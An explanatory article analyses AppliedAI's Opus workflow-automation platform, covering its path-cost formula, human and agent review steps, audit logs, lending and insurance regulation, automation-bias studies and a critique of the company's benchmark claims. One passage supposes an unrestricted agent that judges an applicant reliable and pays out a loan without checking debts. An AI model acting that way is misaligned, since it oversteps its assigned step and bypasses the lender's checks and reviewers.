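At launch the model came in two sizes, with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. Middle East AI News reported that the larger was for complex work and the smaller for cases where efficiency mattered most. AppliedAI may have started from Meta's freely downloadable Llama 3 models, which came in the same two sizes, but it withheld the model's architecture and training details. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much the fine-tuning and the graph each contribute. AppliedAI's headline result, a 38 per cent lead over Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a medical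 coding test, is for the two together.

To carry out the tasks in a finished workflow, Bolurfrushan said, the company picks whichever LLM suits each one best.

### Merging the sequences

Each candidate sequence may have good parts, so the system merges them into a Workflow Graph. It first works out which tasks in each sequence depend on which others. Then it adds an arrow between tasks from different sequences wherever the Work Knowledge Graph has one.

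Two invented sequences for the disputed claim illustrate merging. The first follows the traditional method: sort the pages, summarise the sorted file, have a person review the summary, then draft the decision. The second is shorter: summarise the unsorted file with links to the original pages, then draft the decision. If the Work Knowledge Graph shows that a review has sometimes followed a linked summary, merging adds an arrow from the linked summary to the review. This creates a third route, probably the best of the three, which goes from linked summary to review to decision.

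If the merged graph is still in separate pieces, another neural network suggests tasks from the Work Knowledge Graph to join them. It first accepts only perfect matches, then gradually lowers the threshold until everything connects, so hard cases will tend to bring in looser matches.

Merging can also produce a route that doesn't work, because the published procedure checks only whether an arrow in the Work Knowledge Graph connects one task to the next. The arrow shows that the second task has directly followed the first before, but not that it will have everything it needs in a new setting. For example, a decision step might need a patient's policy number, which an earlier task extracted in the original workflow but no task extracts in the merged route.

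### Choosing the cheapest path

The last step picks one route through the merged graph. The researchers define the cost of a path as a weighted sum:

*C* = *a* × compute + *b* × time + *c* × model use

The weights *a*, *b* and *c* reflect how much each kind of cost matters, and the cost of a path is the total cost of its tasks. In the table below, compute and model use are in dollars and time is in minutes. The weights are 1, 0.5 and 1, so a minute counts as much as 50 cents. All the numbers are invented.

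| Path | Compute | Time | Model use | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort, summarise, review, draft | 4 | 96 | 16 | 68 |
| Linked summary, review, draft | 2 | 36 | 10 | 30 |
| Linked summary, draft | 2 | 6 | 10 | 15 |

A person can compare the costs of three paths by hand, but a large graph may contain millions of paths, so Opus uses Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding the shortest route through a network. The usual version adds up the costs of the links, as a route planner adds up the lengths of roads, but AppliedAI modified it to add up the costs of the tasks.

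In the example, the algorithm begins with the two possible first tasks, sorting at a cost of 38 and the linked summary at 11. It extends the linked summary, which has the lower cost, and can then reach the review for a total of 26 or the draft decision for 15. The draft decision now has the lowest total and leads straight to the output, so the search ends there. The algorithm never extends the sorting path because sorting alone has a higher cost than the whole winning path.

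### What the cost formula leaves out

The winning path has no review because the formula has no term for accuracy. A review adds to a path's total, and the mistakes it catches don't reduce that total. Changing the weights can't fix this. If two paths are identical except that one includes a review, their totals differ only by what the review adds, which is never negative. The formula also has no term for wages, so it treats a physician's time like any other time.

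Leaving out the sorting step, however, was the right choice, as AppliedAI's engineers had found with the real medical files. But the algorithm drops both steps because it accounts for each task's cost and not its contribution, so it can't distinguish a pointless step from a valuable one.

The researchers present the explicit formula as an advance over GPTSwarm, a framework for coordinating groups of AI agents, which they say relies on an abstract measure of usefulness. A formula with three named costs is easier to inspect, but it doesn't reward correct answers, as a measure of usefulness can.

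Elsewhere in the 2024 *Opus* paper, the researchers write that optimisation should meet limits on accuracy as well as time and cost, and that the system stores the success rate of past work for use at this stage. They decline to describe the cost model in full, so the working system may have been better than the published formula. Forbidding any path that goes directly from summary to decision would fix the example, because the algorithm would then choose the linked summary with a review, at a cost of 30. A review is also safer inside a task than as a separate one, because the algorithm can't remove part of a task, though it could still replace that task with a cheaper version that has no review.

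The cost formula also omits the arrows' weights, although the researchers write that the optimisation uses them. The modified algorithm counts only the costs of tasks. A natural way to include the weights would be to add −ln(*w*) to the cost for each arrow, so that unusual steps cost more. An arrow with one past occurrence would add 2.35, and an arrow with thirty would add 0.05.

Suppose the direct arrow from linked summary to decision had one past occurrence, and the two arrows through the review had thirty each. The shortcut would then carry an extra penalty of 2.25. The review adds 15 to the total, so the penalty would have to be multiplied by almost seven before the algorithm kept the review. Even then, it would keep the review because reviews are customary, which is a weaker reason than their ability to catch errors.

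A path is also a single line, while many processes have branches that must all be completed. In the medical coding work at Healthpoint, the billing code depends on the facts in the record, the patient's problems and the level of risk. If a graph showed these as three parallel branches, an algorithm looking for the lowest-cost path would take one and skip the other two. The researchers avoid this by placing the tasks one after another, and they acknowledge that treating a workflow as a sequence is a simplification. It gives up one of the main attractions of automation, software's ability to do several things at once.

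AppliedAI's later *Opus* paper (November 2025) addresses the missing accuracy term by scoring workflows on their likelihood of success as well as their cost. Kingston's *Research Summary* lists more criteria for comparing candidate workflows, including expected quality, compliance and the need for human oversight.

### Designing a workflow in the current product

Customers no longer have to begin with a file and a manual. According to AppliedAI's developer page *Generate a Workflow*, they can send a request in plain language, and AI agents then design and build the workflow. Bolurfrushan gave FWDstart the example of a request for "vendor onboarding for a chemical manufacturing plant". An assistant asks which country the plant is in, what software the company uses and what it wants to improve. This conversation handles much of what the 2024 design assigned to the Intention encoder, and lets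 the customer correct a wrong guess immediately.

AppliedAI's *One Platform for the full AI Automation Cycle* promises a working draft "in seconds", but Bolurfrushan said the first draft gets the customer 80 per cent of the way. He said that in an eight-hour session, a customer might generate a workflow three or four times and revise it about 30 times. Someone who tests and revises a workflow that often has a good chance of noticing a missing review, if they know it should be there. This makes the gap in the cost formula less dangerous than it would be in a fully automatic system.

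For the May 2026 version, AppliedAI describes a team of ten specialised "Build Agents" under a coordinator. They include a Process Architect, a Policy Officer, a Risk Manager and a Quality Assurance agent. The Large Work Model still powers the redesign of a customer's process. The agents keep the process's start and end points and look for a more efficient route between them. The design now explicitly includes reviews by people or other agents, but AppliedAI's announcement doesn't explain how the agents decide where to put these reviews, or when an AI agent may do the checking instead of a person.

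## How Opus runs, checks and records work

Once a customer settles on a workflow, Opus runs it separately for each claim or application. AppliedAI calls each run a Case and each task a person does within it a Job. Before the 2026 version, "Job" meant the whole run, and some documentation still uses it that way.

Suppose a lender uses Opus for personal loans. Its workflow reads an applicant's payslip, works out their monthly income, and compares it with their debts. It sends doubtful applications to a loan officer and pays out approved loans.

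### From payslip to payment

The applicant starts a Case by filling in a form on the lender's website. According to Opus' *Case Introduction*, the website's software first retrieves the list of inputs the workflow takes from Opus. It then creates the Case, uploads the payslip and starts the workflow. The Case uses the latest active version of the workflow unless the lender specifies another.

The workflow's first step fetches the applicant's existing accounts from the lender's records. AppliedAI is retiring the step that customers used for this, according to a notice in Opus' *Import Data*. Its replacement, the Integrations Task, connects to more than 3,500 outside services and can send data as well as fetch it. Because sending data adds risk, the Opus documentation recommends read-only credentials for workflows that don't need to write. Files can also move or go missing, so AppliedAI suggests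 checking that each import succeeded before the workflow continues.

A text extraction step in the loan workflow then turns the payslip into text, and an AI agent finds the monthly income and returns it as a single number. The person who sets up the workflow, called the builder, describes this task in plain language. Opus then drafts a list of smaller steps for the agent, along with its inputs and outputs. The builder can edit the list or convert it into Python code. For simpler jobs, the builder can use Opus' *Custom Agent* step, which sends a prompt to a model of the builder's choice and returns a single piece of text.

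A short piece of code divides the applicant's monthly debt payments by this income. A Decision Agent then applies the lender's rule that a loan officer must look at any application where the result is above 40 per cent. Despite its name, this step doesn't have to use AI. The builder can write the rule as a logical expression, which works the same way every time, or in ordinary English. AppliedAI warns in Opus' *Human Decision Agent* that Opus may interpret an English rule differently than the builder expects, and recommends logical expressions for important decisions.

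Even a simple threshold may take some care to set up. Opus' *Decision Agent* page lists operations for equality, matching text and empty fields but not "greater than", although it gives "amount greater than 1000" as an example. A builder who can't find that operation can do the comparison in code and pass the result to the Decision Agent as a yes or no.

The Decision Agent runs immediately, so nobody can override it. If the lender wants a person to choose the path, the builder must use a Human Decision Agent, which waits for an answer until a deadline. Since November 2025, that person can also change the values in the step, according to Opus' *Release Notes* (2025). When information is missing, a Human Task pauses the Case until someone supplies it.

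### Human and AI review

If the debts exceed 40 per cent of income, a second agent drafts a recommendation and the Case pauses for human review. The draft is necessary because a review can directly follow only an agent, a Human Task or text extraction (Opus' *Review Task* lists them). The loan officer accepts or rejects the recommendation. If the builder has allowed editing, an officer who rejects it can also correct it before the Case continues. The builder must set the next step for both acceptance and rejection, or the workflow may not work correctly.

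The builder also sets the reviewer's deadline. When AppliedAI added this setting in October 2025, the deadline could be from one to 24 hours. If that limit still applies, an application that arrives at six on a Friday evening will pass its deadline before anyone is back at work. A Case can end permanently as "timed out", but AppliedAI's guide to reviews doesn't explain whether a missed deadline causes this. A lender should find out before relying on the feature, since the applicant would still be waiting for an answer.

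The alternative to human review is Agentic Review, in which other AI agents check the output. They can pass it, fail it or, if the builder allows it, correct it without asking anyone. AppliedAI recommends Agentic Review for large volumes of work where the builder can clearly define "correct", and human review where someone must use judgement or be accountable.

Its example of a good criterion is that a date must be written in the order year, month, day. An agent can meet this criterion and still get the date wrong. For example, 03/04/2026 means 4 March on an American document and 3 April on a British one, and either date would pass if written in the required order.

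Finally, the workflow can send a payment request to the lender's payment system through Opus' *External Service* step, which works with any system that accepts requests over the web in a common format called REST. Opus 2.0 lets builders set automatic retries, which help when a system is briefly unavailable but are risky for payments. If the payment system sends the money but its confirmation gets lost, a retry could pay the applicant twice unless that system detects the duplicate. Cancelling a Case doesn't bring back the money, so any review has to come before this step.

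### What Opus 2.0 makes predictable

AppliedAI announced Opus 2.0 in April 2026, began releasing it on 4 May and dated its release notes 2 June. According to TechNode Global, the company argues that general-purpose agents working on open-ended tasks can't meet regulators' demands for auditable records, reproducible results and duties divided among different people. To meet these demands, AppliedAI breaks each process into a directed acyclic graph and ties the agent in each step to typed inputs and outputs, meaning that each piece of data must be of a declared kind, such as a number, a date or a file.

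In the loan workflow, the agent that reads the payslip can only return a number, and the graph determines what happens to that number. An unrestricted agent might read the payslip, decide that the applicant looked reliable and send the money without checking any debts. Much of this control existed before version 2.0. The Opus documentation shows that the Builder, the editor in which customers design workflows, already stopped them from connecting incompatible types or making steps loop back. The new version makes the typing stricter.

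The fixed order is an advantage, but Cases can still take different paths through a workflow, because the data in each Case determines which branch it takes. If an agent produced that data, its mistake can send the Case down the wrong branch. Customers also have some control over how strict the system is, because type enforcement is among the settings that builders can configure in Opus' *v2.0 (Jun 2, 2026)* (2026).

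Customers can also set permissions in advance. The roles in Opus' *Workspace*, which uses the older terms, are Admin, Builder, Operator and Reviewer. A Reviewer can only complete the reviews assigned to them, but a Builder can edit a workflow, run it and complete reviews. One person could therefore write the lending rules and then approve a loan under them, which separation of duties should prevent. Opus 2.0 lets customers define their own roles and choose who can view, edit or fully control each workflow, review or policy. A lender can now separate these jobs, but it has to set up the roles to do so.

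### An output that passes every check and is wrong

Suppose the applicant uploads a December payslip showing a $4,000 salary and a $3,000 annual bonus, for a total of $7,000. The lender's policy excludes bonuses, but the agent returns the total.

| | Agent's version | Correct version |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | $7,000 | $4,000 |
| Monthly debt payments | $2,100 | $2,100 |
| Debt payments as a share of income | 30% | 52.5% |
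| Next step | Payment | Loan officer |

The agent's answer is wrong, but it is a number, as the workflow requires, and it is positive, believable as a salary and printed on the payslip. An Agentic Review that checked for a number in dollars would pass it. The rule then processes the wrong figure correctly and sends the Case straight to payment, so the loan officer never sees an application that needed attention.

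The builder could make this mistake less likely by asking the agent for salary and bonus as two separate numbers and letting code apply the policy on bonuses. Besides checking the format, the types would then require the agent to make the distinction it missed. The builder could also have a person review the agent's output before the rule chooses a path. Both remedies depend on someone foreseeing the problem, and payslips have many others, such as unpaid leave, back pay and currencies.

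Opus 2.0 also has a "judge" step that evaluates an agent's accuracy and compliance with guidelines while the agent works. If the guidelines mention bonuses, the judge may well catch this error. But deciding whether another agent has interpreted a payslip correctly also takes judgement, so the judge can be wrong too. AppliedAI's release notes don't give an error rate for it.

Even when a workflow's steps run in a fixed order, the same payslip may get a different answer next year. AppliedAI says its agents draw on memory and records of earlier runs, and that Opus can switch between models. These features should improve results over time, but they may also change an agent's answers. A lender can fix the steps by asking Opus to use a particular version of a workflow, but AppliedAI doesn't say whether this also fixes the agent's memory and the model behind it. Release 2.0 has a setting for self-learning,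 which a lender that has to reproduce old decisions would have good reason to turn off.

### The audit log

If a supervisor later asks about the loan, the lender can retrieve the Case's log. According to Opus' *Case Audit Log*, the log lists which steps ran, in what order, with which inputs and outputs, and which ones failed. For the December payslip, an investigator would see the document as the input, $7,000 as the output, and that the Case skipped the loan officer. Finding the mistake might take only minutes with this record, but the lender would already have paid out the money.

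A regulated firm also needs to know who approved what and when. AppliedAI promises timestamps for all of this, but its developer documentation is less clear. One version of Opus' *Job Audit Log* listed a time, an actor and an action for each entry. Another version listed each step's inputs, outputs and "runtime metadata", which varied by type of step. AppliedAI has since deprecated that log in favour of the Case log. The Case log's published description mentions neither times nor reviewers' names, though the detailed data for each step may well include them. A lender can find out by running a test Case with a human review and reading the record it produces.

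AppliedAI describes Opus's audit trail as immutable, meaning that nobody can alter it, but in October 2025 it added a button for deleting Jobs, which at the time were whole runs. The claim can still be true if the log survives when someone deletes the run. If it doesn't, the lender needs to restrict who can delete runs, or copy the logs to its own storage.

The log may also contain explanations, as *Opus by AppliedAI* lists the rules that applied and the "rationales" among the log's contents. A logged rule is good evidence of why a Case took one path, because the software applied it. An agent's rationale is weaker evidence because it is more text from a model, which can sound sensible without describing what produced the answer.

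### What regulators require

Under the European Union's AI Act, a system that assesses the creditworthiness of individuals is "high-risk", except when its purpose is to detect fraud. The Act also lists systems for pricing life and health insurance as high-risk, but not those that private insurers use to handle claims. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their life. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee them effectively, including by interpreting an output, overriding it or stopping the system. Article 26 requires a company that uses such a system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

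These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for systems such as credit scoring.

The Act puts most of its technical duties on a system's "provider", the organisation that develops it. AppliedAI develops Opus, but a lender that builds its own credit workflow with Opus might count as the provider of that workflow. The lender would then have to manage the system's risks, document how it works and make sure it is accurate enough for its purpose. The easier Opus makes it to build such systems, the more customers may have to take on these duties.

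American lenders already have a related duty under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. A lender must generally notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it refuses, it must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Saying that the applicant failed to meet internal standards, or didn't reach a qualifying score, isn't enough. For consumer credit, the lender must keep the application, the information it used and the notice for 25 months, about four times the EU's minimum for logs.

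Opus could make these notices easier to write, because a logical rule such as the 40 per cent limit gives a specific reason. But the reason also has to be true. If an agent mistook a two-week payslip for a monthly one, it would halve the applicant's income. The lender might then refuse the loan and truthfully report that the application failed its debt-to-income rule, even though the income was wrong. The applicant might spot the mistake, but only if the notice included the income figure.

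California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, sets the stricter rule for the disputed health insurance claim described earlier. It bars health insurers from letting an AI tool deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, can make that decision. An Agentic Review therefore can't be the final check on such a refusal in California.

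| Duty | What Opus can contribute | What remains for the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Keep automatic records (AI Act) | A log of each step's inputs, outputs and failures | Keeping the logs long enough and controlling deletion |
| Allow effective human oversight (AI Act) | Steps where a person can accept, reject or edit | Choosing competent reviewers and giving them time and authority |
| Explain refusals of credit (Regulation B) | The rule and figures behind each decision | Making sure that the reasons are true and sending them on time |
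| Leave medical necessity to clinicians (SB 1120) | A pause until the assigned reviewer decides | Checking the reviewer's licence and that they really make the decision |

Opus 2.0 can also compare a workflow with the customer's written policies and list violations. If a lender's policy required a person to review every refusal, for example, Opus might flag a workflow without that step. If the customer writes the right policies, this check would partly make up for the cost formula in AppliedAI's 2024 paper, which left out the benefit of catching errors through review.

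*Opus by AppliedAI* also lists security and AI management certifications, including SOC 2 Type II and ISO 42001, along with "readiness" for the EU AI Act. The certifications help a bank vet a supplier, but "readiness" has no legal standing, and the bank remains responsible for how it lends.

### Reviewers who trust the machine too much

All these rules depend on a human reviewer noticing when the software is wrong, but reviewers often don't. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available information contradicts it. Article 14 of the AI Act names this bias and requires providers to enable the people overseeing a system to stay aware of it.

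Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80 per cent of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. Even among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82 per cent to 46 per cent when the suggestion was wrong.

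A more recent trial is closer to an Opus reviewer's work because the advice came from an LLM. For *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) randomly divided 44 doctors in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in using AI, into two groups. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. One group saw the recommendations unchanged, and the other saw them after the researchers had put errors into three of the six. The first group scored 85 per cent on average and the second 73 per cent.

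That 12-point difference is an average over all six cases, only three of which had errors. If the groups did equally well on the other three, the errors lowered scores on the affected cases by about 23 points. The trial was small and used written cases rather than real patients. Twenty hours of training wasn't enough to remove the bias, but because everyone in the trial had the training, we can't tell whether it reduced the bias.

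Human review in Opus works in much the same way, since the reviewer sees the agent's output and decides whether to accept it. A loan officer who saw the $7,000 income and checked the payslip would find that number there.

Amazon's cloud computing division, AWS, advises companies to save human review for high-risk decisions and give reviewers enough context to make them. In *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, AWS warns that sending every action to a person "produces rubber-stamp approvals". It also recommends recording each reviewer's identity and reasons, and passing the request to someone else if the first reviewer is unavailable. This is a supplier's guidance, not research, but the reasoning is plausible, because a person who has approved 200 correct summaries in a row will probably read the next one less carefully.

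Opus can sort Cases in this way with a Decision Agent, but the sorting may depend on the output that needs checking, as it did with the December payslip. A lender can guard against this by also reviewing a random sample of the Cases that its rules mark as safe. If 2 per cent of those Cases contain an error, a sample of 100 has an 87 per cent chance of including at least one. If reviewers notice only half the errors in the Cases they check, the chance of finding at least one drops to about 63 per cent.

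Another remedy is to make people think before they see the AI's suggestion. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested several ways of doing this, such as asking people to decide first or making them wait for the suggestion. These methods reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than adding explanations did, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped them most.

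In Opus, a builder could approximate the first method with a Human Task. A loan officer would type in the income from the payslip without seeing the agent's figure, code would compare the two, and only disagreements would go to review. This gives up much of the time the agent saves, so it makes sense mainly for the few numbers that the decision depends on.

A lender can also measure how attentive its reviewers are. Airport security software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage to see whether screeners notice them. A lender could do the same with invented applications that contain known errors, as long as the workflow stops them before payment. It would then know what share of these errors each reviewer catches, which it can't learn from an audit log of approvals.

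## Controlled tests of Opus against general AI models

AppliedAI's researchers have published two controlled tests of the methods behind Opus. In the first, from November 2024, Opus and five general LLMs each planned the same medical coding job. In the second, from July 2025, general LLMs wrote workflows with and without one of Opus's preparatory steps. In both tests, the researchers compared the resulting workflows with reference workflows but did not run the resulting workflows on real cases.

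### The medical coding test

The task was outpatient coding, in which the billing code depends on the facts, problems and level of risk in a patient's record. A coder assesses all three from the doctor's notes, the list of tests and prescriptions, and reports such as X-ray results. Fixed rules then determine the code, so the hard part is finding and classifying the right information.

For the test in the 2024 *Opus* paper, senior medical coders wrote a reference workflow as a list of tasks. The researchers asked each system for its own list, with a title and description for every task, and averaged the results of ten attempts. The large version of Opus had a larger Large Work Model and a larger Work Knowledge Graph than the small one.

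GPT-4o, which was also one of the rivals, decided whether each task on a system's list matched one in the reference. It could use each reference task only once. The researchers calculated five scores from these matches:

- Coverage is the share of tasks that match.
- Kendall's tau compares the order of the matched tasks. It is 1 if every pair is in the same order as in the reference, about 0 if the order is random and −1 if it is reversed. The researchers multiplied it by coverage.
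- Dynamic time warping also compares order, but stretches one list to fit the other. The researchers multiplied this by coverage too.
- Cosine similarity compares the meaning of matched tasks, with a zero for each task that has no match.
- BLEU, a score from machine translation, counts the words and phrases that matched tasks share, again with a zero for each unmatched task.

The last column below is the simple average of the five.

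| System | Coverage | Kendall's tau | Time warping | Cosine | BLEU | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus large | 0.721 | 0.498 | 0.715 | 0.485 | 0.361 | 0.556 |
| Opus small | 0.746 | 0.083 | 0.719 | 0.546 | 0.235 | 0.466 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.254 | 0.058 | 0.250 | 0.283 | 0.017 | 0.172 |
| o1-preview | 0.271 | 0.056 | 0.255 | 0.202 | 0.001 | 0.157 |
| GPT-4o | 0.208 | 0.005 | 0.195 | 0.264 | 0.005 | 0.135 |
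| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.083 | 0.202 | 0.078 | 0.209 | 0.012 | 0.117 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.108 | 0.102 | 0.102 | 0.142 | 0.011 | 0.093 |

### What the 38 per cent means

AppliedAI's headline claim is that Opus large and Opus small outperformed Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 38 and 29 per cent. These are differences in percentage points, since Opus large scored 0.556 and Claude 0.172. Read as ordinary percentages, they understate the result, because Opus large scored about 3.2 times as much as Claude and Opus small about 2.7 times.

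The mean in effect counts coverage twice, though, because the time warping score is between 0.94 and 0.99 times coverage for every system. Leaving out the time warping score raises the ratio between Opus large and Claude slightly, to 3.4, so the lead doesn't depend on the double counting.

Coverage is easier to interpret. All seven coverage figures are consistent with ten attempts at matching a reference list of 24 tasks (0.721, for example, is 173 matches out of 240), and no shorter list is consistent with them all. If the list had 24 tasks, Opus large found about 17 in a typical attempt, Opus small 18, Claude six and Gemini Flash two. Even if GPT-4o had overlooked half of Claude's correct tasks, Claude would have found only about 12, still well behind both versions of Opus.

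This reading also means that the researchers divided by the number of tasks in the reference, although the paper defines coverage as a share of the tasks in the generated workflow. That would explain why four rivals' cosine scores are higher than their coverage, which is impossible if both are averages over the same tasks. It doesn't explain Gemini Flash's order score of 0.202, because Kendall's tau can't exceed 1, so multiplying it by a coverage of 0.083 can't give more than 0.083.

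Dividing by the length of the reference penalises short plans. A model that correctly described the whole job in eight broad tasks could match at most eight of the 24 reference tasks, for a coverage of 0.33. Some of the rivals' low scores may come from describing the work in less detail, which a user could fix by asking for more detail.

The scores for order show a weakness in Opus small. Dividing Kendall's tau by coverage gives roughly 0.69 for Opus large, so about 85 per cent of its matched pairs were in the reference order. The figure is 61 per cent for Claude and 56 per cent for Opus small, barely above the 50 per cent expected by chance. But the reference order isn't the only correct one, since a coder can assess the facts, the problems and the risk in any order. If the 24 tasks fell into three equal blocks, one for each assessment, a perfect plan that took the blocks in reverse would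 have a tau of −0.39.

The paper compares the models on a single job using five measures, and both Gemini models beat Opus small on one of them, Kendall's tau. Middle East AI News instead reported that both versions of Opus beat the general models "across four key benchmarks".

### Did Opus already have the answer?

Opus had two advantages in the test. Besides the prompt that the other models got, it received sample medical records with identifying details removed. It could also search the Work Knowledge Graph, and AppliedAI's researchers had mapped how coders work at Healthpoint, the Abu Dhabi hospital that shares owners with the company.

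The paper doesn't specify whether the Healthpoint map went into the graph, or whether the coders who wrote the reference worked at Healthpoint. But the graph evidently held knowledge about this kind of coding, since the researchers write that the small model's good result "holds true only when the knowledge relevant to the use case" is in its smaller graph.

The BLEU scores suggest the graph held something close to the reference itself. If Opus large wrote about as many tasks as the reference has, its matched tasks had an average BLEU of about 0.50, against 0.07 for Claude's by the same calculation. In *WorkflowPerturb*, Kanda, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) had an LLM reword half the steps in finished workflows, and the results also scored 0.50 against the originals. They calculated BLEU over whole workflows rather than task by task, so the comparison is rough. Still, two people who describe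 the same task independently seldom share that much wording. The most likely explanation is that the graph and the reference drew on the same text. That text could be the American Medical Association's guidelines, but the general models had probably seen those in training too.

Opus could consult the graph during the test, while the general AI models could not. The comparison fairly reflects what AppliedAI sells, because the graph is part of the product, and a hospital that wants to automate outpatient coding would benefit from it. But the test gives little idea of how Opus would do on a job that isn't in the graph.

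The researchers could have tested what the Large Work Model adds to the graph by giving Claude the text that Opus retrieved. If Claude had then done as well as Opus, customers wouldn't need a special model. The paper concludes that "standard RAG approaches" (retrieval-augmented generation) can't do the job either, but the test doesn't support that, because the paper doesn't describe any of the five rivals as having a retrieval system.

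Running each system ten times reduces the effect of chance variation in its output, but the test used only one job and one reference, so the results may depend on which job the researchers chose. By contrast, *Assessing the Business Process Modeling Competences of Large Language Models* (2026) covers 17 open models and 105 pairs of a written description and a process diagram. In its own paper, AppliedAI thanks SRH University of Applied Sciences Heidelberg for overseeing the results and methodology, but doesn't describe what the university checked.

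A good plan can also produce wrong codes. A workflow that includes "assess the level of risk" gets credit for that task even if the agent doing it would misjudge half the patients.

### The test of 1,000 requests

The July 2025 *Opus* paper deals with requests that mix several jobs, such as paying suppliers and answering complaints. Opus should write a separate workflow for each job, whereas a general model may combine them all in one.

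The researchers tested a step that separates the jobs in a request before the LLM writes any workflows. One call to the LLM lists the request's inputs, processes and outputs. A second call groups them into Intentions, one for each job, and the LLM then writes a workflow for each Intention separately. For comparison, the same LLM wrote workflows directly from the whole request.

All the requests were synthetic. The researchers generated descriptions of single jobs from 1,000 registered services in 100 industries, then put one to ten of them in each request. They made 100 requests for each number of jobs. The reference for each job was a workflow that an LLM had written from that job's description alone.

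Only three of the nine models have workflow results for all ten levels. Their cosine similarity to the references was as follows.

| Jobs in the request | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, direct | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, separated | o1, direct | o1, separated | o3-mini, direct | o3-mini, separated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
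| 5 | 0.17 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

The researchers report gains of up to 65 points in cosine similarity. The average gain over the ten levels is about 63 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 16 for o3-mini and 7 for o1. When there were two jobs, separating them slightly lowered o1's score.

### Ten jobs and one workflow

Much of Claude's gain comes from returning the right number of workflows. The scoring formula pairs the model's workflows with the references in the way that gives the highest total, then calculates

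*S* = √(sum of *s*² ÷ *N*)

where *s* is the similarity of each pair and *N* is the number of workflows in the larger of the two sets. If a model returns one perfect workflow for a request with ten jobs, the sum is 1 and *N* is 10, so it scores √(1/10), or about 0.32. Ten mediocre workflows with a similarity of 0.5 each would score 0.5.

Claude's direct score is almost exactly inversely proportional to the number of jobs, falling from 0.44 with two to 0.08 with ten. This would be expected if Claude returned a single workflow every time and the researchers took a plain average, without the squares and the root in their formula. If so, Claude's one workflow had a similarity of about 0.84 to the job it matched best, compared with an average of 0.89 when the jobs were separated. Nearly all of the 80-point gain at ten jobs would then come from the nine workflows Claude left out.

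Those workflows do matter, since a customer who asks for ten needs all ten. But failing to notice that a request contains several jobs is easier to fix than designing them badly.

For requests with a single job, where there is nothing to separate, adding the step changed cosine similarity by between −1 and +4 points across the eight models with results. GPT-4o also judged the workflows on a scale of 0 to 10. Its overall scores rose by between 1 and 15 points when converted to the same 0-to-100 scale.

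The results for o1 are the best evidence that the step improves the workflows themselves. With ten jobs, o1's direct cosine score of 0.73 suggests that it returned most of the ten workflows. But GPT-4o rated them only 0.33 overall, compared with 0.71 when the jobs were separated, and their BLEU score was a third of the score with separation. The workflows were probably less detailed because o1 had to fit them all into one answer. Writing each workflow in its own answer avoids that constraint, whether or not the model first sorts everything into inputs, processes and outputs. The researchers compared only two conditions, so they can't tell which part of their method helped.

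An appendix explains the missing results. A model writing directly must fit every workflow into one answer. The researchers allowed 10,000 tokens (fragments of words) for each workflow and stopped testing a model when the total would exceed its limit. GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o have results for up to three jobs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two DeepSeek models have them for up to two, and Claude 3 Opus has no workflow results. That leaves results for 42 of the 90 possible combinations of model and level. The paper's charts compare the models' average gains, although some averages cover ten levels and others cover two.

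The scores with separated jobs also show an unexplained pattern. Going from one job to two lowered the cosine similarity of all eight models by about 7 per cent. But the models differed greatly in how well they separated the two jobs, with errors ranging from 0.21 for o3-mini to 0.60 for o1 on a scale of 0 to 1. A model that separated the jobs badly should have lost more. One possible explanation is that every model wrote its workflows from the same set of separated jobs, in which case the scores depend less on each model's own ability than they appear to.

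Finally, the researchers used the same LLM to write the references and the workflows under test. This isolates the effect of the separating step, as they intended, but it means the scores measure how consistent a model is with itself. If a model always left out the step where a person checks a payment, its reference would lack that step too, and the omission would not lower its score.

This test used neither the Large Work Model nor the Work Knowledge Graph. Its good results came from general models run within a better procedure, so this test, too, doesn't show how much the Large Work Model adds.

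### How far to trust the scores

Both tests depend on automatic scores. WorkflowPerturb, built by a group mostly from Microsoft, shows what some of these scores can detect. Microsoft had spent more than two years running a system that turns troubleshooting guides into workflows. Whenever engineers changed it, they had to decide whether a new workflow was still as good as the approved one, and the available scores weren't much help.

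Kanda and colleagues therefore altered 4,973 reference workflows, using LLMs to delete steps, merge steps or reword them without changing their meaning. They applied each change to 10, 30 and 50 per cent of the steps, which gave 44,757 altered versions. A good score should fall steadily as more steps are deleted, but stay the same when steps are only reworded.

| Score | 10% of steps missing | 30% missing | 50% missing | 50% reworded |
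|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain F1 (matching steps in order) | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| BLEU | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| BERTScore | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.99 |

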